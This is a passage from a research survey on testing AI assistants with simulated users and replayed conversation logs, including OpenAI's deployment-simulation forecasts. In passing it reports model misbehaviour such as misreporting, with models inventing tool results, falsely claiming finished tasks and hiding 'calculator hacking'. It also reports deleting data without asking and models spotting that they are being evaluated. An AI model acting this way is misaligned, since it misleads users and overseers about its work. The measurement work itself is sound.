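- A prompted simulator, which had instructions such as to keep messages short and to leave if too annoyed
- An example-based simulator, which also saw the three most similar real conversations before writing each message
- A fine-tuned simulator, which they trained on the real conversations

For the main test, the example-based and fine-tuned simulators used only conversations with the helpful assistant. Each simulator then had 300 conversations with the unhelpful one. The table shows how far their behaviour was from that of real users of the unhelpful assistant, measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions). A distance of 0.4 for turns means that, for some number of turns, the share of conversations with at most that many turns differs by 40 percentage points.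 For comparison, the first column of figures gives the distance between two groups of real users of the helpful assistant.

| Behaviour | Two groups of real users | Prompted | Example-based, helpful assistant only | Fine-tuned, helpful assistant only | Fine-tuned on both assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of turns | 0.033 | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 | 0.673 |
| Words written | 0.045 | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 | 0.217 |
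| Turns with a question | 0.021 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.055 | 0.082 |
| Stating preferences | 0.017 | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 | 0.443 |
| Accepting recommendations | 0.095 | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.075 |
| Rejecting recommendations | 0.029 | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 | 0.108 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.079 | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.157 |

Meshi and colleagues measured 11 behaviours. The example-based simulator was closer to real users than the prompted one on ten of them, and the fine-tuned simulator was closer than the prompted one on nine. They write that the example-based simulator generalised better than the fine-tuned one, but their figures show the fine-tuned simulator doing better on eight of the 11.

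In the reverse test, an example-based simulator given only conversations with the unhelpful assistant was also closer than the prompted simulator to real users of the helpful assistant, on nine of the 11 behaviours. Its distance from those users on the number of turns was 0.283, compared with 0.791 for the prompted simulator.

Learning from real conversations therefore seems to help even when the assistant changes. But the last two columns of the table suggest that this test may not have required much adaptation. On eight of the 11 behaviours, the simulator trained only on the helpful assistant's conversations was closer to real users of the unhelpful assistant than the simulator trained on both assistants' conversations. Chance differences in training may explain this, or the unhelpful assistant may have changed what people wrote so little that a simulator could do well without adapting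 to it.

Distances to real users also don't measure whether a simulator changes its behaviour by the right amount. Measuring this requires comparing the change in simulated users with the change in real ones, as the stance gap does for challenges and endorsements. Meshi and colleagues' charts show that both data-driven simulators became more frustrated with the unhelpful assistant, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations. According to Meshi and Goldman, the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient. The data-driven simulators changed in the right direction, but a language model judged their frustration, and that model exaggerated the difference between the assistants when it rated real users.

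Conversations from all three simulators were easy to distinguish from real ones. A classifier trained on the conversations did so with 99% accuracy, and a simple method that looked only at which words and word pairs appeared reached 92%. The study also covers just one kind of unhelpful assistant, so its simulators might react less realistically to an assistant that refuses requests or repeats itself.

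### Assistants trained against a simulator

A simulator's habits can shape an assistant trained against it. In the 283-participant training study described at the start, Suh and colleagues also found that assistants trained against role-playing simulators failed to generalise to other simulators.

A likely reason is that the assistant learns to suit one conversation partner. If its simulated users always answer questions fully and never leave, training does not reward it for keeping its questions short. A simulator trained on logs avoids some of this, but it learned its reactions from people using an older assistant. As training changes the new assistant's replies, the simulator must increasingly respond to conversations unlike any in those logs. A developer could check for this during training by periodically testing the assistant with a simulator built from different logs and with a small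 number of real people.

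## Comparing real and simulated users at the same point in a conversation

If researchers start a simulator partway through a logged conversation, it has to answer exactly the same reply that the real user answered. This same-history comparison needs neither new participants nor access to the original assistant. It has five steps:

1. Take a log of a real conversation.
2. Cut it just before one of the user's messages.
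3. Give the simulator everything before the cut and have it write the next message.
4. Score the real and simulated messages with the same instrument, such as a word count or a language model that labels objections.
5. Subtract the real score from the simulated one, average the differences within each conversation, and then average across conversations.

The researchers then discard the simulated message, so a later cut in the same conversation again starts from what the real user wrote. They average within each conversation first because one person's messages tend to be alike, and treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

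### Why the assistant cancels

For a history h, let r(h) be the average score of the messages real users would write next, and s(h) the average for the simulator. The comparison estimates

same-history gap = the sum, over all histories, of P(h) × [s(h) − r(h)]

where P(h) is how often real users and assistant A produced that history. Both terms in the bracket are responses to the same replies. If the simulator follows the users' response rule exactly, every bracket is zero, whichever assistant wrote the replies.

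The assistant still affects which histories occur. In the earlier invented example, real users object after 20% of disagreements and 8% of agreements, and assistant A disagrees in 5% of its replies. The perfect simulator, which seemed 3 points too argumentative when judged by the raw gap, now has a gap of zero. The simulator that objects to 8.6% of replies of either kind also has a gap of zero, even though it objects 11.4 points too rarely after disagreements and 0.6 points too often after agreements. These errors cancel because of A's mix of replies (0.05 × −11.4 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0). Reporting the gap separately for each kind of reply would reveal them.

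### Customers who paid and customers who didn't

In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen applied the method to 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents seeking partners for their adult children, and 793 of them eventually paid. These parents were deciding whether to spend their own money, whereas many studies of simulators rely on paid participants with an assigned goal. Chen removed everything after the first payment so that later messages couldn't reveal the purchase.

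Chen sampled 193 conversations with buyers and 181 with non-buyers, and cut each at 30%, 60% and 90% of the user's messages, giving 1,109 comparisons. A Claude model simulated the parent from the conversation history and a profile that included education, income and the child's age. A language model assigned each message to one of five stages, scored from 0 to 4: resisting, exploring, engaging, considering and deciding. If the real parent wrote "busy" (resisting) and the simulated one asked about the price (considering), the difference was +3.

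Chen's main measure compares the two groups:

contrast = average difference for non-buyers − average difference for buyers

Proposition 1 of the paper shows that two kinds of error cannot affect this contrast. The first is a labelling error that depends only on the history. If the labelling model overrates every message after a certain history by an amount b(h), the subtraction removes it:

[s(h) + b(h)] − [r(h) + b(h)] = s(h) − r(h)

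The second is a constant fault in the simulator. If every simulated user is half a stage too keen, both groups' averages rise by half a stage and the difference between them stays the same.

The proof assumes that the labelling error adds the same amount to both messages. This can't be strictly true on a five-stage scale, because a message already at the top can't go higher. More seriously, as Chen acknowledges, the labelling model might mislabel curt messages as resistance, which would affect the contrast if non-buyers write more curtly than buyers. When Chen had a DeepSeek model relabel 150 conversations, the contrast was 0.35, close to the original 0.30. The result is therefore probably not specific to one labelling model, though both models could make the same error, and no human checked the labels.

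The table shows the average differences in stages. The last column weights the two groups by their shares of all 2,790 conversations, in which 28% of customers paid.

| Simulator | Non-buyers | Buyers | Contrast | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | +0.40 | +0.09 | +0.30 | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek | +0.43 | +0.10 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Claude, told that it may be uninterested | +0.10 | −0.19 | +0.29 | +0.02 |

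Chen concludes that simulators reproduce buyers almost exactly but fail to imitate customers who lose interest. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages and considered a purchase in 21.9%. For the Claude simulator in the first row, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%.

### Hindsight in the contrast

Even a perfect simulator could show a positive contrast. Suppose that after a certain history, half of the customers write "busy" and never buy, while the other half ask about the price and later buy. A perfect simulator produces each message half the time, so its average score is 1.5, which is 1.5 stages above the real non-buyers and 1.5 below the real buyers. This gives a contrast of 3, even though the simulator follows the customers' response rule exactly, because it has no information about which customer it is simulating. *Controllable User Simulation* describes the same look-ahead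 problem, but in simulators that learn from whole-conversation labels rather than in the test.

The last column of the table is a better measure, because a perfect simulator's differences average to zero over all customers. The ordinary Claude simulator overstates customers' interest by 0.31 of a stage on average, which supports Chen's basic finding that simulated customers are too interested. The instructed version is off by only 0.02.

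Chen argues that the instruction merely moved the error from non-buyers to buyers, because the contrast hardly changed. But a perfect simulator with the same contrast would score about +0.08 for non-buyers and −0.20 for buyers, almost the same as the instructed simulator. The instructed simulator may still misjudge who is losing interest, since errors after different histories can cancel out, but these figures don't show that it does.

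Hindsight could also make the contrast grow during a conversation, even with a perfect simulator, because later messages reveal more about who will buy. For the ordinary Claude simulator, the contrast grew from 0.05 at the 30% cut to 0.15 at 60% and 0.71 at 90%, which Chen interprets as a failure that worsens during the conversation. The weighted average was 0.24, 0.39 and 0.30 at the same cuts, so it did not rise steadily.

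Chen's comparison of responses to different sales tactics is more useful because it doesn't divide customers by what they did later, although buyers are still overrepresented. After a sales pitch, real customers were considering a purchase in 45.3% of their messages and simulated ones in 75.2%. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. The difference between a pitch and a question was 41.8 percentage points for real customers and 70.5 for simulated ones. The agent may have pitched mainly to people who already seemed interested, but the simulator responded to those same people's conversation histories. A developer who relied on this simulator would probably overestimate how well pitching works.

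Despite the paper's title, the test doesn't measure whether customers leave, because every cut comes just before a message that a real customer sent. Huang's sample for *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* included people who stopped replying, which shows how researchers can cover departures too.

### The third message in WildChat

*Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) used the method earlier to examine what WildChat users wrote after their first exchange. The simulator received the user's opening message and the chatbot's reply, usually from GPT-3.5, and had to write the user's next message or predict that there wouldn't be one. The study ran nine models with 46 prompts on 2,000 English conversations and compared the simulated and real messages on 21 measures of vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style.

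They mostly used correlations rather than average differences, for example to test whether simulated messages were longer where real ones were longer. A thorough comparison needs both measures. A simulator that always wrote three times as much as the real user would have a perfect correlation despite a large average difference. If its messages instead had the right average length but no relation to the real ones, both the average difference and the correlation would be zero.

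The correlations were low, but people didn't do much better. Twelve annotators who hadn't contributed to WildChat wrote 1,273 responses for the same task. They matched the original users better than the simulators did on grammar, but not on vocabulary, meaning or style. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to come from the difficulty of predicting a stranger's next message. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) allows for this by having a model judge whether a simulated message is a plausible next turn, without seeing the real one. This method accepts several good answers, but it no longer compares the simulator with people.

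The annotators were clearly better than the simulators at predicting when conversations would end. The simulators continued between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time, and all of them had lower F1 scores than a coin toss. F1 combines the share of predicted endings that were correct with the share of real endings that were predicted, so it heavily penalises a simulator that rarely ends a conversation.

F1 can also rank a bad simulator above a perfect one. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses it to compare real and simulated criticism of the assistant at 9,484 points in real conversations. Suppose users criticise the assistant 20% of the time after every conversation history. A perfect simulator also does so 20% of the time, but its criticisms coincide with the real ones only by chance, so it gets an F1 of 0.20. A simulator that always criticises gets 0.33. Comparing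 average rates would correctly show a gap of zero for the perfect simulator and 80 percentage points for the one that always criticises.

### Limits of comparing one message at a time

A same-history comparison measures how closely simulated users' responses match real users' responses, but only on histories that the original assistant, A, helped to produce. If A never refused a request, none of these histories contains a refusal, so the comparison can't test how realistically the simulator responds to one. Another assistant, B, could be given a logged history and write a reply that refuses the request, but the log would have no real person's response to that refusal.

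Errors also can't build up in this test, because the simulator returns to the real conversation at every cut. If each simulated message had a 5% chance of taking the conversation somewhere the real user wouldn't have, the test would measure a 5% error rate at every point. But if the simulator ran freely, about 40% of conversations would have diverged after ten messages.

*CTE-Bench* (2026) measured this build-up of errors in language models that imitate software. When the models continued from their own predictions, the first mistake typically came at the second or third step, and no model got all ten steps right in more than 9.8% of cases. This is only an analogy for simulated users, because a person, unlike a piece of software, has many correct responses.

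Simulating whole conversations with the original assistant can reveal a simulator's total error. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) had simulated customers talk to the same customer service model that real customers had used. In their test data, 51.24% of real customers gave their contact details. Among customers simulated by general-purpose models, the share ranged from 5.8% to 79.7%, depending on which model simulated them. Differences between assistants can't explain these gaps, because real and simulated customers talked to the same one. But these percentages don't show how much of the error was present from the first message and how much built up later.

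The real user's earlier messages can also make a simulator look better than it is, because by the tenth message it has nine examples of the person's spelling, tone and patience to copy. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that even short samples of dialogue can help a pretrained model (one that has learned to continue text but has had no training as an assistant) take on a particular speaker. They tested such models on histories from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, among other collections. On a scale where 1 means two sets of texts are indistinguishable, the pretrained models' messages scored 0.95 to 0.97 when compared with real ones, and versions trained as assistants scored substantially lower.

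Kang and colleagues also warn that pretrained models can drift off topic and away from the user's goal in long conversations. A model could therefore do well when the earlier user messages come from a real person, but still drift when it has written them all itself. To measure how much the real messages help, researchers could reword them in a neutral style, keep the assistant's replies unchanged, and repeat the test.

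Ivey and colleagues found that, in 100,000 conversations, the style of the user's opening message was a better predictor of how well the simulator would match the user's next message than the style of the chatbot's reply. Simulators did best with polite users who made few typing errors and so already wrote somewhat like a language model. A good score may therefore partly reflect the choice of users rather than realistic reactions to the assistant.

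### Reweighting logged conversations

The reweighting described earlier can shift a same-history comparison from A's mix of replies towards B's. The user terms in a conversation's probability are the same with either assistant, so they cancel and leave one ratio for each reply before the message being scored:

weight = [B(x₁ | u₁) / A(x₁ | u₁)] × [B(x₂ | u₁, x₁, u₂) / A(x₂ | u₁, x₁, u₂)] × …

Applying these weights to the same-history differences gives the gap on the histories that real users would have had with B. For the simulator that objects to 8.6% of all replies, the gap changes from zero to 0.30 × −11.4 + 0.70 × 0.6 = −3.0 points, which is its simulator gap with B, obtained without anyone talking to B. As before, the method requires overlap.

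The weights become extreme after only a few replies. In the running example, each disagreement has a ratio of 6 and each agreement a ratio of 0.74. The table shows what happens to 1,000 of A's conversations, each with three replies, if these ratios don't depend on what came before.

| Disagreements in three replies | Weight | Conversations expected among A's 1,000 | Share of B's conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
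| 0 | 0.40 | 857 | 34% |
| 1 | 3.3 | 135 | 44% |
| 2 | 26.5 | 7 | 19% |
| 3 | 216 | 0.1 | 3% |

Seven conversations have to represent 19% of everything that happens with B. If two of those seven users were unusually irritable, the estimate would change noticeably. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) gives a common formula for how much information remains:

effective number of conversations = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

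The effective sample size equals the actual number of conversations when all the weights are equal. Here, it falls from 1,000 to about 430 after one reply, 80 after three and 15 after five. Reweighting is no longer workable after ten replies, because at least four of the ten would be disagreements in 35% of B's conversations but in only about one of A's 1,000.

Small differences between assistants are easier to handle. If A asks a question in 10% of its replies and B in 20%, a thousand weighted conversations still carry about as much information as 350 unweighted ones after ten replies. Researchers can also reduce this loss by studying early messages, whose weights contain only a few ratios.

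In the theory of learning from recorded decisions, this exponential growth in the data needed is called the curse of horizon (*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, 2025). No method can avoid the curse in general without further assumptions, according to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025).

Using the exact text of each reply makes the problem far worse. A reply's probability is itself the product of the probabilities of its words (strictly, its tokens). If B gives each word of a 300-word reply a probability 2% higher than A does, the ratio for that reply is about 380. Researchers would also need the probabilities that A gave to its own words, which public logs don't normally include.

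*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids explicit weights by training a model on the logs to simulate what would happen with a new agent. For conversations, that model would have to be a user simulator, so the answer would depend on the same kind of model that researchers wanted to test.

### Weighting and matching on features of the reply

Weighting on a few features of each reply, such as its length or whether it asks a question, is more practical. Saito and Joachims (2022) developed this approach in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* for systems that choose among many possible actions, such as recommending films. In their small example, the old system never took one of three actions, so ordinary weighting has no data on that action, and another action gets a weight of 4. When they weight on a feature that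 the actions share, the old data covers every value of the feature, and the largest weight is 1.5.

The method gives the right answer if the reply affects the user only through the recorded features. Saito and Joachims show that when this assumption fails, the remaining bias depends on how strongly the omitted features affect the outcome, how much the two systems differ, and how well the recorded features identify the exact action.

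Suppose that tone also matters in the running example. Users object after 18% of polite disagreements and 38% of blunt ones. A is polite in 90% of its disagreements, so its users still object after 20% of them. B is polite in half of its disagreements, so its users object after 28%. B's true objection rate is 14.0% (0.30 × 28% + 0.70 × 8%), but weighting on disagreement alone gives 11.6%. The 2.4-point difference is entirely due to tone. There would be no bias if users didn't care about tone or if both assistants were equally polite when they disagreed.

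Adding tone to the features corrects the estimate but makes it much noisier. Only five of every thousand messages in A's logs follow a blunt disagreement, and each now has a weight of 30. The thousand messages now give an estimate about as precise as 180 equally weighted ones would, down from 430. To reduce this kind of noise, Saito and Joachims sometimes leave out features that matter little, accepting a small bias.

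Researchers can also group replies by overall similarity instead of choosing features by hand. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) does this by sharing information between generated sentences with similar embeddings. This avoids very large weights and adds little bias if similar sentences have similar effects. That condition could fail with users, since a polite correction and a rude one may be close in meaning but provoke different responses.

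Weighting on coarse features still gives imprecise estimates when the dataset is very small. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, which weighted on the coach's tool use and style, had 280 rated replies from seven students. On a score that combined user ratings with measures such as whether the tools worked, the estimate was 0.304 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.524) for always using a tool and 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. The study also had to estimate how likely the original coach was to make each choice, which is another source of error.

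Matching uses the same features without weights. If real users talked to A and simulated users talked to B, a researcher can compare their messages after similar replies to similar requests. In the original example, which leaves out tone, real users would object after 20% of A's disagreements and a perfect simulator after 20% of B's, so the false 3-point gap would disappear. Matching excludes replies that have no counterpart, so the result describes only situations that both assistants produce.

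Matching has the same weakness as weighting when it omits a relevant feature. If users also react to tone, a perfect simulator objects after 28% of B's disagreements, while real users object after 20% of A's. A researcher who matched only on disagreement would wrongly attribute this 8-point gap to the simulator. Matching on tone as well would remove the gap, so a gap that shrinks as the researcher adds features probably came at least partly from differences between the assistants.

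## Testing a new assistant on conversations held with an old one

The same-history comparison keeps the assistant's replies and replaces the user's next message. Developers can also do the reverse. They keep a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, delete the old assistant's answer and have a new assistant write another. This shows how the new assistant handles real requests before anyone has used it.

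But users wrote those requests to the old assistant. Suppose someone asks for a holiday idea, the old assistant suggests Rome, and the user writes "too hot, somewhere further north". A new assistant that would have suggested Oslo now has to answer a complaint that the user would not have made about Oslo. Researchers call this an off-policy history, because another model's policy (its rule for choosing what to write) produced the assistant's side of the conversation. A history is on-policy if the model under test wrote that side.

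Suppose a developer wants to know how often assistant B will make some kind of mistake, and has only the logs of assistant A. Replaying those logs gives

F(B,A) = the sum, over all histories, of P_A(h) × f_B(h)

where P_A(h) is how often users and A produce the history h, and f_B(h) is the probability that B's reply to it contains the mistake. After B's release, the true rate will be F(B,B), with P_B(h) in place of P_A(h). The forecast is wrong to the extent that B's histories differ from A's in ways that affect how often B makes the mistake. Jahani and colleagues' replay of old image prompts on a newer model was a simple case of the same substitution, with no conversation before each prompt.

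### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI published a large test of this method in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, and delete everything after each one.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
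3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use these rates as the forecast.
5. After release, measure real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were unsafe content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine were faults such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

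OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of unsafe content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Forecasts based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in seven.

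The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were less impressive when compared with the assumption that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. They were closer to the real rates in 11 of 20 categories, and their average score was no better. They did better where it mattered most, beating the assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues fixed these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates, and later corrected mistakes in the figures they compared the forecasts with.

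### Separating the histories from the replay

A forecast can fail because the old histories differ from the new ones, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the product accurately. For example, a web search may return different results from those the model would have received in ChatGPT. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had real users, and then had it answer histories from its own conversations as well as from GPT-5.2's. The total error is the product of two ratios:

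forecast ÷ real rate = [GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2 histories ÷ GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4 histories] × [GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4 histories ÷ real rate for GPT-5.4]

In the first bracket, the same model answers through the same software, so only the histories differ. The second bracket compares the replay with the real product, using histories from the same source.

The change of histories caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any of the 20 categories. The largest total error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as many. If the histories account for a factor of no more than 2.5, the replay must account for a factor of at least 8.

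Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and the software that ran ChatGPT. They have since fixed that difference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports a later check that replayed GPT-5.5 on the model's own conversation histories. The resulting rates of unsafe content were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones. By then, the software had changed too much for OpenAI to fairly check its original forecasts for GPT-5.5.

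The total error alone could not have shown this, because its two parts can cancel each other out, as a simulator gap and an assistant effect can.

### What the factor of 2.5 covers

This is good evidence that an off-policy history can do only modest harm to a forecast. The result also reflects changes in the users, their tasks and the news, because the GPT-5.2 conversations date from December and January and the GPT-5.4 ones from March. These changes may have added to the effect of the old assistant's replies or partly hidden it.

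Chance also contributes in the rarest categories. The forecast for extremist content was 1.3 cases per 100,000, or two or three replies in a sample of about 200,000. Rates also drift while the model stays the same. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week with one model than between one model and the next, although the largest changes were between models. OpenAI also updated its hidden instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, as these should be closest to the ones the new model will have.

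GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also come from the same company, appear in the same product and probably answer many requests in similar ways, so their users are responding to similar replies. The result is weak evidence of what would happen if a terse assistant replaced a talkative one, or if one company's model replaced another's.

Most importantly, the study measured the assistant's behaviour, which can be much less sensitive to the change of histories than the user's behaviour is. In the earlier invented example, users object to 8.6% of A's replies and 11.6% of B's. Suppose that B wrongly gives in to 10% of objections, and makes a similar mistake in 1% of its other replies. Leaving aside opening messages, the two rates are:

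- Forecast from A's histories: 0.086 × 10% + 0.914 × 1% = 1.77%
- True rate with B's histories: 0.116 × 10% + 0.884 × 1% = 2.04%

The forecast is wrong by a factor of only 1.15, although users object 35% more often with B than with A. For the error to reach a factor of 2.5, users would have to object to 38% of B's replies, more than four times as often as with A. So an assistant could change its users' behaviour a lot without causing a larger error than those OpenAI found.

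Williams and colleagues regenerated only one reply in each conversation. They say that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. Perhaps earlier turns matter little for these faults. The extra turns may also have removed one error and added another, since they require new user messages, and a simulated user introduces errors of its own. OpenAI still lists longer simulations as a possible improvement, and expects users to adapt their requests to what a new model can do.

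### The same test with WildChat

Williams and colleagues repeated the test with public logs. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations, and compared the rates of faults in these replies with the real rates in ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent ChatGPT histories. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have less of a given fault 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

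It would be a mistake to treat the gap between 1.75 and 2.44 as the cost of using another assistant's histories, because three things changed together:

| | Recent ChatGPT histories | WildChat histories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 2025–2026 | 2023–2024 |
| Users | ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data | Visitors to a free public chatbot |
| Assistant | An earlier GPT-5 model | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 |

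The sampling also differed. The ChatGPT histories could end at any user message, whereas the WildChat histories always ended with the user's last message before leaving. Many WildChat histories also contain very few replies from the old assistant. In the sample Sheahan and Carroll used for their companion study, about 67% of conversations had only one or two user messages, so most of the histories contained at most one earlier reply.

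Sheahan and Carroll found that the forecasts were much worse for six faults linked to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tool results. By one measure, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other faults. GPT-3.5 could not browse the web or run a long task in WildChat, so its conversations there contain little of this work. But people in 2023 were also less likely to ask for it, so even here the assistant's limits are not the only cause of the poor forecasts.

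Researchers could separately analyse conversations that consist of a single user message. These contain no assistant reply, so if WildChat forecasts were just as poor for them, the period and the users would be a more likely explanation than the old assistant's replies. Researchers could also have one new model answer conversation histories from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, taken from the same months and matched by task, although the users would still differ.

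### How earlier replies change later ones

Off-policy histories would be harmless if assistants ignored the earlier conversation. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by editing the assistant's side of finished conversations. A simulated user revealed each of 627 tasks, including programming, mathematics and database queries, a piece at a time to one of five models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The researchers then replayed the same user messages, but replaced every assistant reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

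Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval for the rise 0.013 to 0.041). Models can do worse with long histories, so Li and colleagues tested whether shortening the history had raised the scores. In 264 conversations, they also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.068 with the long filler and 0.069 with the short one, so length doesn't explain the improvement.

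The small average combines large gains and large losses. Removing the old replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions, but lowered them by 0.133 on programming, perhaps because the model could no longer see the code it had to revise. Removing the replies also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average by 0.149, while the other four models' averages rose.

Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. The result changed in 26% of conversations, but the overall success rate rose by only 5.6 percentage points. Changes in opposite directions may also cancel out in OpenAI's forecasts. A new model's reply to a particular user could depend heavily on what the old model had written, and the forecast rate across 200,000 users could still be about right.

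Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. On average, 57.6% of these replacements left the score unchanged. But 63.7% of the conversations contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the result, and in 48.4% of those with a right-or-wrong answer, replacing a single reply changed the answer from wrong to right.

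These last two figures probably overstate the effect. The researchers chose conversations that went badly and made about six attempts to improve each one, so some would have improved by luck. When they repeated 60 of the strongest interventions twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

The experiment is also a much harsher test than replacing one competent assistant's replies with another's. A real person who received only "Acknowledged" would soon have complained, but the recorded user messages stayed the same. The results therefore exclude any effect that works through the user, as Li and colleagues point out.

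Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had four models reply to user messages in real conversations from WildChat and a similar collection called ShareLM, where other assistants had written the earlier replies. They estimate that 36.4% of the user messages could be answered without any of the preceding conversation. For those messages, it should matter little which assistant wrote the earlier replies.

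In 14.3% of 729 replies, however, GPT-5.2 wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply, such as an invented fact or a piece of unsuitable code. In one example, a user asked for a different method of grouping data, and the model introduced a bug by keeping a setting from the old method. The conversations had five to ten exchanges, so the share is probably lower in ordinary, shorter ones.

Huang and colleagues then took the 96 cases in the three most common categories and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. None of the faults recurred. That is partly inevitable, since a model can't copy code that is no longer there, but it confirms that the copied material came from the old replies. In a deployment simulation, a new model may copy mistakes from an old model's replies that it would never have made itself, and the forecast will include them in the new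 model's errors.

### Giving two assistants the same histories

Developers who mainly want to know which of two models behaves better can have both answer the same conversation histories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a test on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn for every task, while another language model imitated their tools. A monitoring model flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%).

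When both models are tested on the same past conversations, the more capable one can't look worse merely because staff give it riskier jobs. But the test measures how the two models handle jobs that people gave to earlier models, and Astra's real users may give it different ones.

Shared histories can also suit one model better than the other. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, both models continued conversations that users had held with GPT-5.5. This cancels any fault in the replay that affects both models equally, but only GPT-5.5 was continuing its own conversations. If models repeat mistakes from the histories they read, Sol could repeat GPT-5.5's. A fairer test would add conversations with Sol, once it had users, and check whether the ranking stayed the same.

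A model might also behave differently if it could tell that a conversation was a replay. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to spot tests, it labelled 5.4% of its real conversations and 5.1% of its simulated ones as tests. The similar rates are reassuring, but the simulations used GPT-5.2's own histories, so they don't show whether a model would recognise a replay from another model's writing. In the Codex test, 9.6% of tasks led Astra to mention being evaluated in its reasoning, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding every task in which either model did so hardly changed the result, and Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags.

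### When one new reply is enough

Regenerating one reply works best when the fault would be visible in that reply and the user would probably have sent the new assistant much the same message. A direct request for dangerous instructions is a good example, particularly as an opening message. The method also works well for estimating rates over many conversations, where individual differences can cancel out, and for testing models that resemble the ones in the logs.

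Replaying old conversations is less suitable for faults that build up over a conversation. OpenAI forecast that 10.6 per 100,000 replies would encourage unhealthy emotional dependence, but the real rate for GPT-5.4 was 32.1. The replay must have caused part of this threefold error, because the change of histories accounted for at most a factor of 2.5. But a warmer assistant could also gradually lead people into more dependent conversations, which would be rare in a cooler assistant's logs. For emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, OpenAI also runs tests in which a simulated user responds to each new reply. These simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so the tests help to find failures but don't forecast how often they will occur.

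Finding out how users will behave, such as whether they will object more or leave sooner, requires someone to respond to the new assistant's replies. A simulated user can give a provisional answer, but only testing with real users can show whether it is right.

Regenerated replies can still help a developer decide what to test with real people. Suppose B's replies match A's in length, tone and willingness to help for 90% of histories, but in the other 10% B refuses a request that A granted. Users would probably respond to the matching replies much as they did to A's, so A's logs remain a reasonable guide to how those conversations would continue. The developer could then concentrate the expensive tests with real people on the requests that B refuses.

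## Experiments that share, vary or randomise the assistant

The most direct way to separate the effects of users from those of assistants is to collect new conversations. In the simplest experiment, real and simulated users talk to the same assistant, so differences between assistants cannot explain differences between the two groups. Both groups need the same model version, system prompt, tools and interface, because users may react to any of them.

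### Real and simulated users with the same assistant

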